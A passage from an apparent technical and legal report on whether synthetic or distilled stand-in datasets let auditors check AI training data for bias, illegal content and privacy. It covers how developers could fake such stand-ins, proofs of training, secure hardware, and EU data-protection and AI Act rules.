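This good result also agrees with what Zaccour and colleagues found for noisy counts. Two groups, two outcomes and two predictions make eight combinations, and an auditor at the first level of access receives exactly the counts for these combinations. The synthetic records work because the generator measures those eight counts and builds the records around them. An auditor who needs only these three measures could ask for the counts instead. The records are more useful for further questions, but nothing ensures that the results will be correct. For example, the accuracy of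 a later analysis of older women would depend on whether age happened to be among the random pairs.

### Joining two datasets

Sometimes nobody has a complete dataset to copy. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations but not their race, while a census shows how race and occupation are related but has no data on savings. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) combines two such datasets through the attribute they share. The simplest version draws an occupation, then uses the records for that occupation to draw savings from the bank's data and race from the census.

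This assumes that race and savings are unrelated among people with the same occupation. Suppose half of a city's clerks are Black and half are White, and the bank lends to anyone with large savings. If 60 percent of White clerks and 20 percent of Black clerks have large savings, the real gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. The bank's data shows only that 40 percent of clerks have large savings. In the combined dataset, 40 percent of each group have large savings, so the gap disappears.

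Ramineni and colleagues tested the idea by splitting complete datasets into two sets of columns that shared one attribute. In the best cases, the average fairness measures were within 0.01 of the real ones for sex and race in Adult, and matched them to three decimal places for race in COMPAS. Errors were larger for age in a small set of German credit records. The joined data also reproduced the link between race and income in Adult much better than CTGAN did, even though CTGAN had learned from the complete records.

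The test conditions favored the method in two ways. Both halves of each dataset described the same population, whereas a bank's customers differ from the people in a census. In Adult, the shared attributes included family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", which made sex easy to recover. The method can help an auditor test a model when no complete data exists, but a dataset built partly from a census is poor evidence of what the developer trained on.

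### Why the results differ

The generator matters most, particularly whether it preserves the combination of attributes that the auditor asks about. The generator in *P2NIA* was configured to preserve that combination. Yuan and Wang's generator, which belongs to the same family as MST, lost most of the gaps because it was not configured to keep them.

A generator can also describe one group well and another badly. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, identify several causes, including a generator that is too simple. Suppose men's income depends mainly on education, while women's depends on education and marital status together. A generator that can link income to only one other attribute will describe the men correctly and the women incorrectly, even if the data contain equal numbers of both.

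Another cause is group size. An average calculated from 100 people varies about three times as much as one calculated from 1,000. Privacy noise adds to this variation because it distorts small counts most. However, Andrey and colleagues warn that nobody can predict in general whether noise will widen or narrow the difference in accuracy between groups.

One proposal is to fit a separate generator to each group, so that each group can have its own pattern. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, since each person belongs to only one group. But each generator has fewer records to learn from, which hurts most in small groups, so the method is offered as a partial remedy.

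The remaining differences come from how the results are measured. Yuan and Wang's synthetic data looks good when judged by average error but fails completely when judged by verdicts at a threshold of 0.1. Zaccour and colleagues test whether results land inside a range so narrow that many adequate samples of real records also fail. An auditor deciding whether to accept a stand-in should therefore look for the rate of wrong verdicts at the relevant threshold, which none of these papers gives for synthetic data.

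### What distillation drops

No published simulation has an auditor working from distilled data, but researchers have studied whether models trained on it treat groups and classes fairly. Distilled data is optimized to train accurate models, not to describe the originals, so it can omit anything that contributes little to overall accuracy.

*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how distillation affects small groups when it matches the average features of each class. Suppose a class of "doctors" contains 90 photographs of men and 10 of women, and some feature averages 0 for the men and 1 for the women. The class average is 0.1, so the target for the distilled images is 0.1 away from the men's average and 0.9 away from the women's. With two groups, the distance from one group's average to the target always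 equals the other group's share of the class times the distance between the two groups' averages.

An auditor could not infer the number of women from the distilled images, either. Ten images can average 0.1 if one is clearly a woman and nine are men, or if all ten are mostly male blends, and both sets satisfy the method equally well.

Models trained on distilled data tend to amplify the biases in the originals, according to Moslemi and colleagues. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024), however, reports that distillation amplifies biases in color and background but weakens biases that come from image corruption. In one collection of colored handwritten digits, 95 percent of the images followed a misleading link between color and digit. A model trained on 50 distilled images per class recognized 23.8 percent of the test digits, compared with 91.5 percent when the researchers reweighted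 the originals before distilling. An auditor who trained a model on a distilled set to measure bias in the originals could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

The remedies make distilled data fairer to train on but less useful as evidence about the original data. Moslemi and colleagues replace the class average with a midpoint that gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. *FairDD* (2024) also matches the distilled data to each group directly, regardless of how densely the group's images cluster. Both methods are designed to reduce the influence of group size, so an auditor would find even less evidence of under-representation.

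Distillation also lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation*, the benchmark that also measured membership leaks, the classes that were hardest for a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 generally lost the largest share of their accuracy. An auditor might still learn from a distilled set which classes the original model handles badly, but would overestimate its error rate on them.

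It is less clear whether larger distilled sets reduce this problem. The benchmark found that differences between classes shrank as the sets grew, but *Impact of Data Distillation on Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that they widened, in tests with 1 to 30 images per class on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's finding is about the size of the model's errors, while the later paper compared the model's accuracy on each class. By the later paper's measure, a model that is bad at everything looks fair. With one image per class, accuracy is low for every class, and the differences can grow as the model improves on the easy classes.

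### One illegal image

Auditors may also ask whether the originals include a particular item, or any item of a forbidden kind. Suppose a developer makes a differentially private stand-in (ε = 1) from a billion images, and an auditor tests the stand-in to determine whether the originals contained an illegal image. If there were none, the test raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time.

The limit that differential privacy places on membership inference applies directly to this test. Ignoring δ, if the originals contain one illegal image, the test detects it with a probability of at most

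e¹ × 1% = 2.7%.

If there are three illegal images, the effective ε is three times as large, and the limit is

e³ × 1% = 20%.

The guarantee that prevents an attacker from finding out whether one photograph was in the data also prevents an auditor from finding out, however good the auditor's software is. The table shows the highest possible detection rate in other cases, still with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

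| ε | 1 illegal image | 3 illegal images | 10 illegal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The high figures mean only that the guarantee doesn't rule out an auditor finding the images. A developer could come close to the limits at ε = 1 by counting the illegal images and publishing only that count, with noise added. But this uses the whole privacy allowance on one question. It also requires a reliable way to recognize illegal images, and a developer who had one could have removed them. A general-purpose stand-in has to capture everything else about a billion images, and its maker has no reason to preserve ten of them.

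Repetition makes an item, such as a novel spread over hundreds of training records, both easier to detect and harder to protect. This does not establish whether the stand-in would reveal the novel.

Without a privacy guarantee, an auditor may be able to detect more from the synthetic data, but can't rely on it. Even a generator that reproduces the proportions perfectly will usually leave out very rare items, just as a random sample does. The auditor might still find traces of them by running the same membership attacks as anyone else. But Meeus and colleagues' attack on synthetic text missed most of the planted documents, while the only Dutch person in Yao and colleagues' experiment was easy to detect. An auditor couldn't know in advance whether a particular item would be easy or hard to detect.

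Generators also invent details. Amin and colleagues' test showed that synthetic text can contain a real person's details by coincidence, so an auditor can't treat a match as proof of copying. A table generator can produce a combination of attributes that no original record had, such as a 12-year-old with a mortgage. The auditor can't tell an invented item from a copied one without checking the originals.

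### Which audit questions a stand-in can answer

The table runs from questions about proportions to questions about single items. It assumes that the developer made the stand-in honestly.

| Audit question | Generated data | Distilled data |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the records belongs to a large group? | Yes, if the generator measured that share | No, the maker decides how many examples each class gets, and groups within a class can blur together |
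| How are two attributes related, such as sex and income? | Yes, if the generator measured that pair; otherwise the link may fade | Not reliably |
| Does the model treat groups differently? | Yes, if the data includes the model's predictions and the generator preserved them together with group and outcome; otherwise gaps tend to shrink | Not reliably, since distillation amplifies some biases and weakens others |
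| How large is a very small group? | Roughly at best, because privacy noise can be as large as the group | No |
| Was a text that occurs hundreds of times in the training data? | Possibly, but a failure to find it proves little | Untested |
| Are there a few illegal images? | Hardly ever with strong privacy; by luck without it | No reliable method |
| Is a particular person's record in the data? | No with strong privacy; otherwise sometimes, and an attacker could find out too | Sometimes, if each distilled example comes from few originals, and an attacker could find out too |
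| Does the data contain the exact wording of a test question? | No, since a match may be a coincidence and a missing match proves nothing | No |

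## Faked stand-ins and audits that compute on the originals

The developer makes the stand-in, so a dishonest developer can fake it. The developer can delete embarrassing records before generating the data, adjust the generator until the data looks fair, or start from a cleaner dataset that the model was never trained on. The auditor receives artificial records whether or not the developer cheated, and has no originals to compare them with.

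### Data that looks fairer than it is

Developers already have tools for making fair-looking data, and good reasons to use them. In *FairGen*, Chaudhary, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) remove records that they identify as sources of bias before fitting a generator, to produce fairer data. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) points out that a suitably constrained generator can make fair data from unfair originals. An auditor who assumed that such data matched the originals would miss the bias in them. Fair-looking data also doesn't show that the model is fair, because data can look balanced and still produce unfair models, according to *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023).

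*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warns of "diversity-washing", in which synthetic data makes a dataset look more representative than it is. Its example is a face-recognition evaluation that used synthetic data.

Nobody appears to have tested how well auditors can spot a deliberately faked stand-in. The closest evidence comes from *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), which simulates developers who choose which real records the auditor sees. The auditor requires the ratio between two groups' rates of positive decisions to be at least 0.8, known as the 80 percent standard. A supervisor who holds the full dataset then runs seven statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative. The table shows the highest ratio that a manipulated sample reached without failing any test.

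| What the model predicts | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health insurance | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |

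In three of the seven datasets, a model that should have failed could pass undetected. Two of these models were fairly close to the threshold. The third, for bank fraud, was far from it, but positive cases are so rare in that dataset (about 1 percent) that changing a few records changes the ratio a lot. Larger samples left less room for manipulation. Lafargue and colleagues recommend using them and not letting the developer choose the sample.

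A faked stand-in would probably be harder to detect than a faked sample. An honest sample should match the full data closely, so any large difference is suspicious. An honest stand-in already differs from the originals and can make real gaps look smaller, as happened in Zaccour and colleagues' simulations. A developer caught with a stand-in that looks too fair could therefore plausibly blame the software that generated it.

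### Comparing the stand-in with the model

An auditor who can query the model could train a second model on the stand-in and compare how the two behave. This would expose a crude fake, such as an English-only stand-in for a model that writes fluent Polish. But deleting 1,000 illegal images from a billion would hardly change either model's behavior, and a clean dataset of the same general kind would also produce similar behavior.

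If distillation can partly replace thousands of photographs with ten synthetic pictures, an auditor can't tell from a match in model behavior which photographs the developer used.

An auditor who has the training data can run stronger checks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) bases its checks on a language model's tendency to do temporarily better on text it has just learned from. The developer hands over the data, the order in which the model saw it, and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor samples a little text from each stretch of training and checks whether the model's error on it drops in the next saved copy. In tests on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, sampling 1 percent of the text was enough to expose invented copies and claims to have trained on more data than the developer had. The checks would add about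 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training.

Tests for specific text can't find undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test. Repeating a stretch of training on the declared data can reveal it, because the resulting model won't match the developer's saved copy. This worked when Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 percent computer code to the data for one stretch. But an auditor can realistically repeat only a few stretches, and the method misses modest additions to a small number of stretches. Choi and colleagues therefore say it cannot yet detect copyright violations.

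A developer might also try to pass off a different dataset as the real one by finding other records that would have produced the same training steps. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that existing forgeries of this kind are easy to catch. When a verifier recomputes the steps, the mismatch is often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences that normally arise between computers.

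None of these checks works on stand-ins, because the model never trained on them. Auditors therefore have no memorization to test and no training steps to repeat.

### Commitments and proofs of training

To trust a stand-in without seeing the originals, an auditor would need evidence that the developer trained the model on them, made the stand-in from them by the stated method, and has not swapped them for other data.

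A cryptographic commitment prevents the developer from swapping in different data later. The developer runs the data and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. The code reveals nothing about the data, and the developer can't find different data that produces the same code. If the developer later reveals a record or proves something about it, the auditor can check that the record belongs to the committed data.

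A developer could still commit to a clean dataset and train on another, so the auditor also needs proof that the committed data produced the model. A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the input data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that produces such proofs for training. The developer commits to every record and starts from random parameters or a public model. For each training step, the software records the intermediate numbers in a large grid, along with equations that hold only if the arithmetic is right.

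Division shows how this works, because the equations allow only addition and multiplication. To prove that 7 divided by 3 rounds to 2, the developer supplies the answer 2 and a remainder of 5, and proves that

2 × 7 + 3 = (2 × 3) × 2 + 5.

The remainder has to be at least 0 and less than 6. An answer of 1 would need a remainder of 11, and an answer of 3 would need −1, so only 2 works. The software then encodes the whole grid as polynomials, and the proof includes their values at random points. Two different polynomials agree at so few points that a false calculation would almost certainly show up.

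Once this is done, the auditor can send a program, and the developer returns the program's output with a proof that it ran on the committed data and model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated a copyright audit, which checks that no training image is too similar to a rightsholder's work. The audit cost $108 for 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents each. At that rate, checking a billion images would cost around $100 million. The audit also reveals the model's architecture, though not its parameters.

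Confidential-DPproof applies the same idea to differentially private training. The developer proves that it followed the private training procedure, including adding the noise, without revealing the data or the model. *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning* (Bellet, 2025) explains that this is valuable because attacks can disprove a claimed ε but can never confirm one.

### How large and how fast

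Proving that training happened takes far more work than the training itself. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training runs are long and use randomness, and each step depends on the last. The table lists results for several systems. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) summarizes the earliest, which Policharla developed with Garg and others. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the times for Kaizen and Confidential-DPproof and presents a new system. The figures for fine-tuning come from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

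| System | What the developer proves | Model | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others, 2023 | Training | Logistic regression on 4 GB of data | About 4,000 times the cost of training |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Training | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes per training step |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | Training | MobileNet v2, a small image network | 48 to 328 seconds per image |
| Confidential-DPproof, 2024 | Private training | Up to about 10,000 parameters | Around 100 hours on CIFAR-10 |
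| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | Fine-tuning | Small add-on to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Finished model's score on the auditor's texts | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds |

Checking a proof is much faster than producing one, usually taking well under a second. But if proving a $10 million training run also cost 4,000 times as much as the run itself, the proof would cost $40 billion. The ratio varies between models and proof systems, so this is only an illustration.

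The figures for language models look much better because the proofs cover less. The fine-tuning proof applies to LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four days, which is practical, but the proof doesn't cover the much larger dataset used to train the original model.

In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The system doesn't prove anything about training. An unusually good score on a novel would suggest that the model had memorized it, though the model could also have picked up passages from quotations and reviews. The times cover the main operations in the model, not a complete proof. Liang and colleagues consider proving every training step of a large language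 model impractical with current techniques.

An auditor who may see some of the data can use a method that takes less computation. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) has the developer commit to a record of every fine-tuning step before the auditor chooses which steps to recompute. The prototype caught a false record in the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5 percent when there is one and 41 percent when there are ten.

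Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual records. In tests on a smaller model, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent for two versions of cheating in which the developer changes the learning rate. It increased audit time by 38 percent when the developer skipped steps, because the records of skipped steps did not stand out.

### Valid proofs of misleading facts

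A proof can be correct and still mislead the auditor. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model could pass a zero-knowledge audit with over 99 percent accuracy but score below 30 percent on new data from the same source. The training and the proof were both genuine, but the developer knew the audit data in advance and had chosen training data to suit it. Of nine published proof schemes, six were at least partly vulnerable to manipulated training data.

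As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose that the developer commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data. Suppose an auditor wants a model to be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. With 10,000 fresh records, the auditor can accept any model that gets up to 7 percent of them wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9 percent would then pass less than once in 1,000 audits.

The order of steps matters for stand-ins too. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' design, the auditor tells the developer which group to examine before the developer makes the synthetic data. A dishonest developer could then adjust its original records for that group, unless it had already committed to those records.

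The remedy does not work for proofs of private training, because the developer has to supply the training data. The developer can duplicate a person's records, which can leave that person with much weaker protection than the certificate suggests. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person digitally sign their own record so that the developer can't duplicate it, but they have not built this.

### The missing proof for stand-ins

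No published system appears to prove that a stand-in came from committed data by the stated method. ZkAudit could in principle prove this, since the program the auditor sends could be a synthetic data generator. *A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation* (2022) lets the data holder verify that synthetic data reveals nothing beyond a set of statistics chosen in advance. This protects the data holder but doesn't help an outsider who suspects the data holder of cheating.

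Outside checks are also rare in commercial practice. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, compared the privacy claims of seven synthetic-data tools and listed a third-party evaluation for only one, Syntho. MOSTLY AI has security certifications, but these cover how a company handles data, not what its synthetic records reveal.

Any proof system for stand-ins would have to specify who chooses the generator's random numbers. A developer who chooses them can run the generator many times and submit the most flattering result, and an auditor who knows them can subtract the privacy noise. To prevent both, the developer could commit to a secret random number before the auditor names another, and the generator could use the two combined.

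The proof would be easiest for stand-ins generated from tables of noisy counts. The generator uses the originals only to produce those counts, so the developer would only have to prove that the counts are right. The auditor could then generate the artificial records from them without the developer's help. VerDP, a system described in *PAC to the Future* (2026), already provides proofs of this kind for differentially private queries. For a neural generator, the developer would also have to prove that the training was done correctly, and proofs of private training have only been practical for models with up to about 10,000 parameters.

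### Running the auditor's code on the originals

An auditor who can get trustworthy answers from the originals has much less need for a stand-in. The developer can provide those answers with zero-knowledge proofs or, more simply, by running the auditor's code on the originals.

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a system in which the developer puts its data and model on a server, along with mock versions of both. The auditor downloads the mock versions, writes a program that works on them, and submits it. The developer reads the program and, if it approves, the auditor can download the result of running it on the real data. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, says it has worked with leading AI companies and governments while developing and deploying its tools, but it doesn't report what any audit found.

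OpenSAFELY, a system of this kind for health research, lets researchers study the records of patients in England without getting a copy. They write their code on dummy data, the code runs where the records are already stored, and staff check the results before releasing them. In 2020, Williamson and colleagues used it to study 17 million adults, 10,926 of whom died of causes related to COVID-19. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and deprivation, they found that Black and South Asian people were almost 50 percent more likely to die of COVID-19 than white people.

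But OpenSAFELY was not auditing anyone, and the organizations that held the records had no reason to fake them. An AI developer might load a cleaned-up dataset onto the server, and the auditor's program would then give correct answers about the wrong data. The auditor would still need a commitment to the dataset and some proof that the model was trained on it, because running code on the originals removes only the need to prove where the stand-in came from.

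Secure hardware reduces how much the two sides must trust each other. A secure enclave is a processor, or part of one, with a secret key that the manufacturer builds in. Only the enclave can read data encrypted for it. The enclave also produces a signed hash of the software it is running, so both sides can confirm it is the program they agreed on. If the program also hashes its input, the auditor can check that the data matches the developer's commitment. If the training itself ran in secure hardware, the hardware could sign a record linking the data to the finished model, which would take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

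*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties want to rely on cryptography alone, and secure hardware if they are willing to trust it. But in 2025, an attack called TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure processors, in some cases including the keys that sign these statements. A developer usually has physical access to its own servers, so an auditor might prefer a machine in a neutral data center.

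### Approving questions and answers

Answers can leak information about the originals even if the auditor never sees a record. Suppose an auditor asks how many patients in a dataset have HIV and learns that 412 do. The auditor then asks for the same count without women born on March 3, 1961, and gets 411. If only one such woman is in the data, the auditor now knows her diagnosis. Each question looks harmless, so a reviewer who considers them one at a time could approve both. Adding noise and limiting the total ε across all questions would prevent this but make the answers less accurate.

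In OpenMined's design, the developer approves the questions, so it can refuse any that might embarrass it. An independent reviewer could refuse only questions that would expose people or trade secrets, but the developer would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.

### Stand-ins for writing and testing code

A stand-in is still useful if the final answers come from the originals. Auditors need sample data when writing their programs, because real datasets often contain surprises, such as missing values and dates in several formats. A stand-in for this purpose needs the right columns and formats but not the right proportions. A developer can make one without using the original records, in which case it reveals nothing about the people in them.

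A more realistic stand-in lets the auditor explore as well. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) describes this approach for records of US federal employees. Researchers use synthetic records to look for patterns, check whether there are enough cases to answer a question, and write their code. A verification server then compares their results with the confidential data and reports whether the synthetic results are good enough for the researchers' purpose. Lin and Reiter (2024) point out in *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* that this feedback leaks information too, and they propose a differentially private version. In simulations, it still gave useful information about the quality of the synthetic results.

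A developer gains much less from faking a stand-in under this arrangement, because the reported answers come from the originals. A fake could still influence which questions the auditor asks. For example, if the developer leaves a column out of the stand-in, the auditor may never learn that the column exists.

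## What laws and courts say about access and anonymity

European data protection law covers a stand-in only if it is itself personal data. The auditor then needs a legal ground for using it, must keep it secure and may have to answer requests from the people it concerns. Otherwise, that law lets the auditor keep it, copy it and send it abroad. Separate laws determine whether the auditor can demand the originals or must accept a stand-in.

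### When someone counts as identifiable

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the data holder or another person is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. Data can be anonymous even if some risk of identification remains, as long as the risk is insignificant in practice because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or is against the law.

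Sometimes one organization can identify the people in a dataset and another can't. In September 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on such a case in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB). An auditing firm had received the data.

The Single Resolution Board is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the failure of Spain's Banco Popular, it asked shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, which had prepared a valuation for the decision. Each comment carried a random code instead of a name, and only the Board could match the codes to names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

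The court held that the comments remained personal data for the Board, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other data. The court did not decide whether Deloitte met those conditions.

The Board still lost on the duty to inform. An organization that collects personal data must tell people at the time of collection who will receive it, and the court judged this duty from the collector's perspective. A developer that plans to give auditors coded records of its users should therefore name auditors as recipients when it collects the data, even if no auditor could identify anyone.

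### Hired and independent auditors

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July. The draft applies the ruling to anonymized data in general. The public could comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

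Under the draft, whether data counts as personal for an auditor depends on the auditor's role. If an agency analyzes customer records on a retailer's behalf and the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. If a hospital sends patient records to a research institute that decides for itself what to do with them, whether the records are personal data for the institute depends only on whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

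An auditor who follows the developer's instructions resembles the agency. The developer can compare every artificial record with the originals, so it could recognize one that closely follows a real person's record. That artificial record would then be personal data for the auditor as well. An auditor who chooses the questions and methods resembles the institute. Independence makes an audit more credible, and it can also help a stand-in count as anonymous. But an independent auditor who holds similar data from other audits also has more means of identifying people.

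The auditor also has to consider who might receive the stand-in next. If the auditor is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who might be able to identify people from it, it is personal data for that transfer and indirectly for the auditor too. The EDPB says rogue employees and cybercriminals may need to be considered, and it warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people.

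### Three criteria for anonymous data

The EDPB proposes three criteria. Data that meets all of them counts as anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The examples in the last column apply the criteria to the kinds of leaks described in earlier sections.

| Criterion | When data meets it | A stand-in that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of attributes relates to a single person | Generated patient records that include a copy of a real one |
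| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | Paraphrased forum posts that software can match to the authors' accounts |
| No Inference | Nobody can learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own data and could affect them | Generated records of patients with one disease, in which a nationality appears only because one real patient had it |

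The third criterion is the most important for generated and distilled data, which usually contain no real records. The EDPB mentions synthetic data here because someone may be able to query it with known facts about a person and learn new ones. A dataset can also fail the criterion through membership inference. In the draft's example, an attacker uses a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club's members to work out that a man named Alex belongs to the club.

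A correct guess about a person counts against the third criterion only if it depends on that person's data. If an analyst can't trace how a guess was made, the EDPB suggests producing the anonymized data again without that person's records. If the guess works equally well, it came from general patterns. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, so a proof with a small ε is strong evidence that the criterion is met. An ε of 8 or 10 is much weaker evidence.

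The whole dataset counts as personal data unless the risk is insignificant for every individual, or the holder treats the risky part separately. This standard is demanding for synthetic data because a developer couldn't rely on a low average risk if an attack exposed a few people, as Yao and colleagues' attack did.

However, an attack must also give the attacker enough confidence to treat someone differently. In the EDPB's example, an attacker estimates the salaries of a large organization's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which one. That doesn't violate the criterion. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is therefore better legal evidence than the average attack advantage.

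Britain kept the GDPR's basic test after leaving the EU. In its March 2025 guidance on anonymization, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. The intruder is a competent person who searches public sources and makes inquiries but has no specialist skills and doesn't break the law. Such a person is unlikely to train hundreds of shadow models, so a stand-in might pass this test but fail against the wider range of attackers that the EDPB considers. In separate guidance on privacy technologies, the regulator warns that synthetic data can expose outliers and recommends assessing that risk.

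### A proposed change to the definition

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organization merely because another could identify the person. This would write into the GDPR a general rule similar to the ruling in EDPS v SRB.

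The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, wanted guidelines instead of a new definition of personal data, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when coded data stops being personal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text circulated among EU governments in May dropped the new definition. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reported in July that Marina Kaljurand, the lawmaker drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes it. A developer would therefore be unwise to plan a stand-in around the proposed change.

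### Making a stand-in uses the originals

Even if the stand-in is anonymous for everyone, the developer has to process the originals to make it. The EDPB therefore requires a legal ground for this step, and a further exemption if the originals reveal sensitive facts such as health or ethnicity. The developer can rely on the same ground as for the earlier processing if making the stand-in is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. Whether an outside audit serves the same purpose as training a model is debatable.

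The developer also has to tell people that it will use their data this way, and to document the method and the tests. Those documents would help an auditor decide how far to trust the stand-in. If the developer collected the originals unlawfully, making an anonymous copy doesn't make that collection lawful.

Data that is anonymous under the GDPR can still raise copyright or trade secret issues. For example, a distilled image that closely resembles a photograph may infringe the photograph's copyright even if neither image shows a person.

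### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act does not require regulators to accept stand-ins. Article 74(12) entitles national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to full access to the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The access must be relevant and necessary for the authority's task, and it can be remote, with security safeguards. Private certification bodies have a similar right when they assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale.

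This right has little practical effect so far. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that became law in July, postponed the European Union's rules that define high-risk AI systems and set their requirements. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

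The same regulation strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The office now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises, examine and copy data, and order the company to preserve it. The office can also appoint independent auditors, which gives them a legal way to obtain evidence even if the developer doesn't volunteer it.

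A company that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This rule would presumably cover a faked stand-in submitted in reply to a request. The fine doesn't help anyone detect the fake, but the office can inspect the originals if it becomes suspicious.

### Synthetic data first in bias checks

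The law does favor stand-ins in one situation, when companies check their own systems for bias. A developer that wants to know whether its model treats ethnic groups differently may need data on ethnicity, which has special protection under the GDPR. The AI Act's new Article 4a lets companies use such data only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't do the job effectively, and they have to record why it can't.

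This permission used to cover only developers of high-risk systems. Since July 27 it has covered developers and users of all AI systems and models. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), lawmakers kept the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary, though the Commission had wanted to relax it.

In Zaccour and colleagues' simulated audits, generated data hid real gaps between groups, which would support a company that says it needs the real records. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues got good results when they specified which links the generator should preserve, so a regulator could ask why the company hadn't tried that.

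The company would usually have to process the protected data to make the synthetic data, even though the synthetic data is meant to spare it that processing. It could use an outside source such as a census instead, as Ramineni and colleagues did, but it would then learn less about its own data.

Article 4a also forbids giving other parties access to the protected data. Under a literal reading, a developer that relies on the article can't show those records to an outside auditor it has hired. The auditor might have to use a stand-in or receive only counts. Regulators have a separate right of access.

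### Public summaries

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have to disclose much less to the public. The AI Act requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

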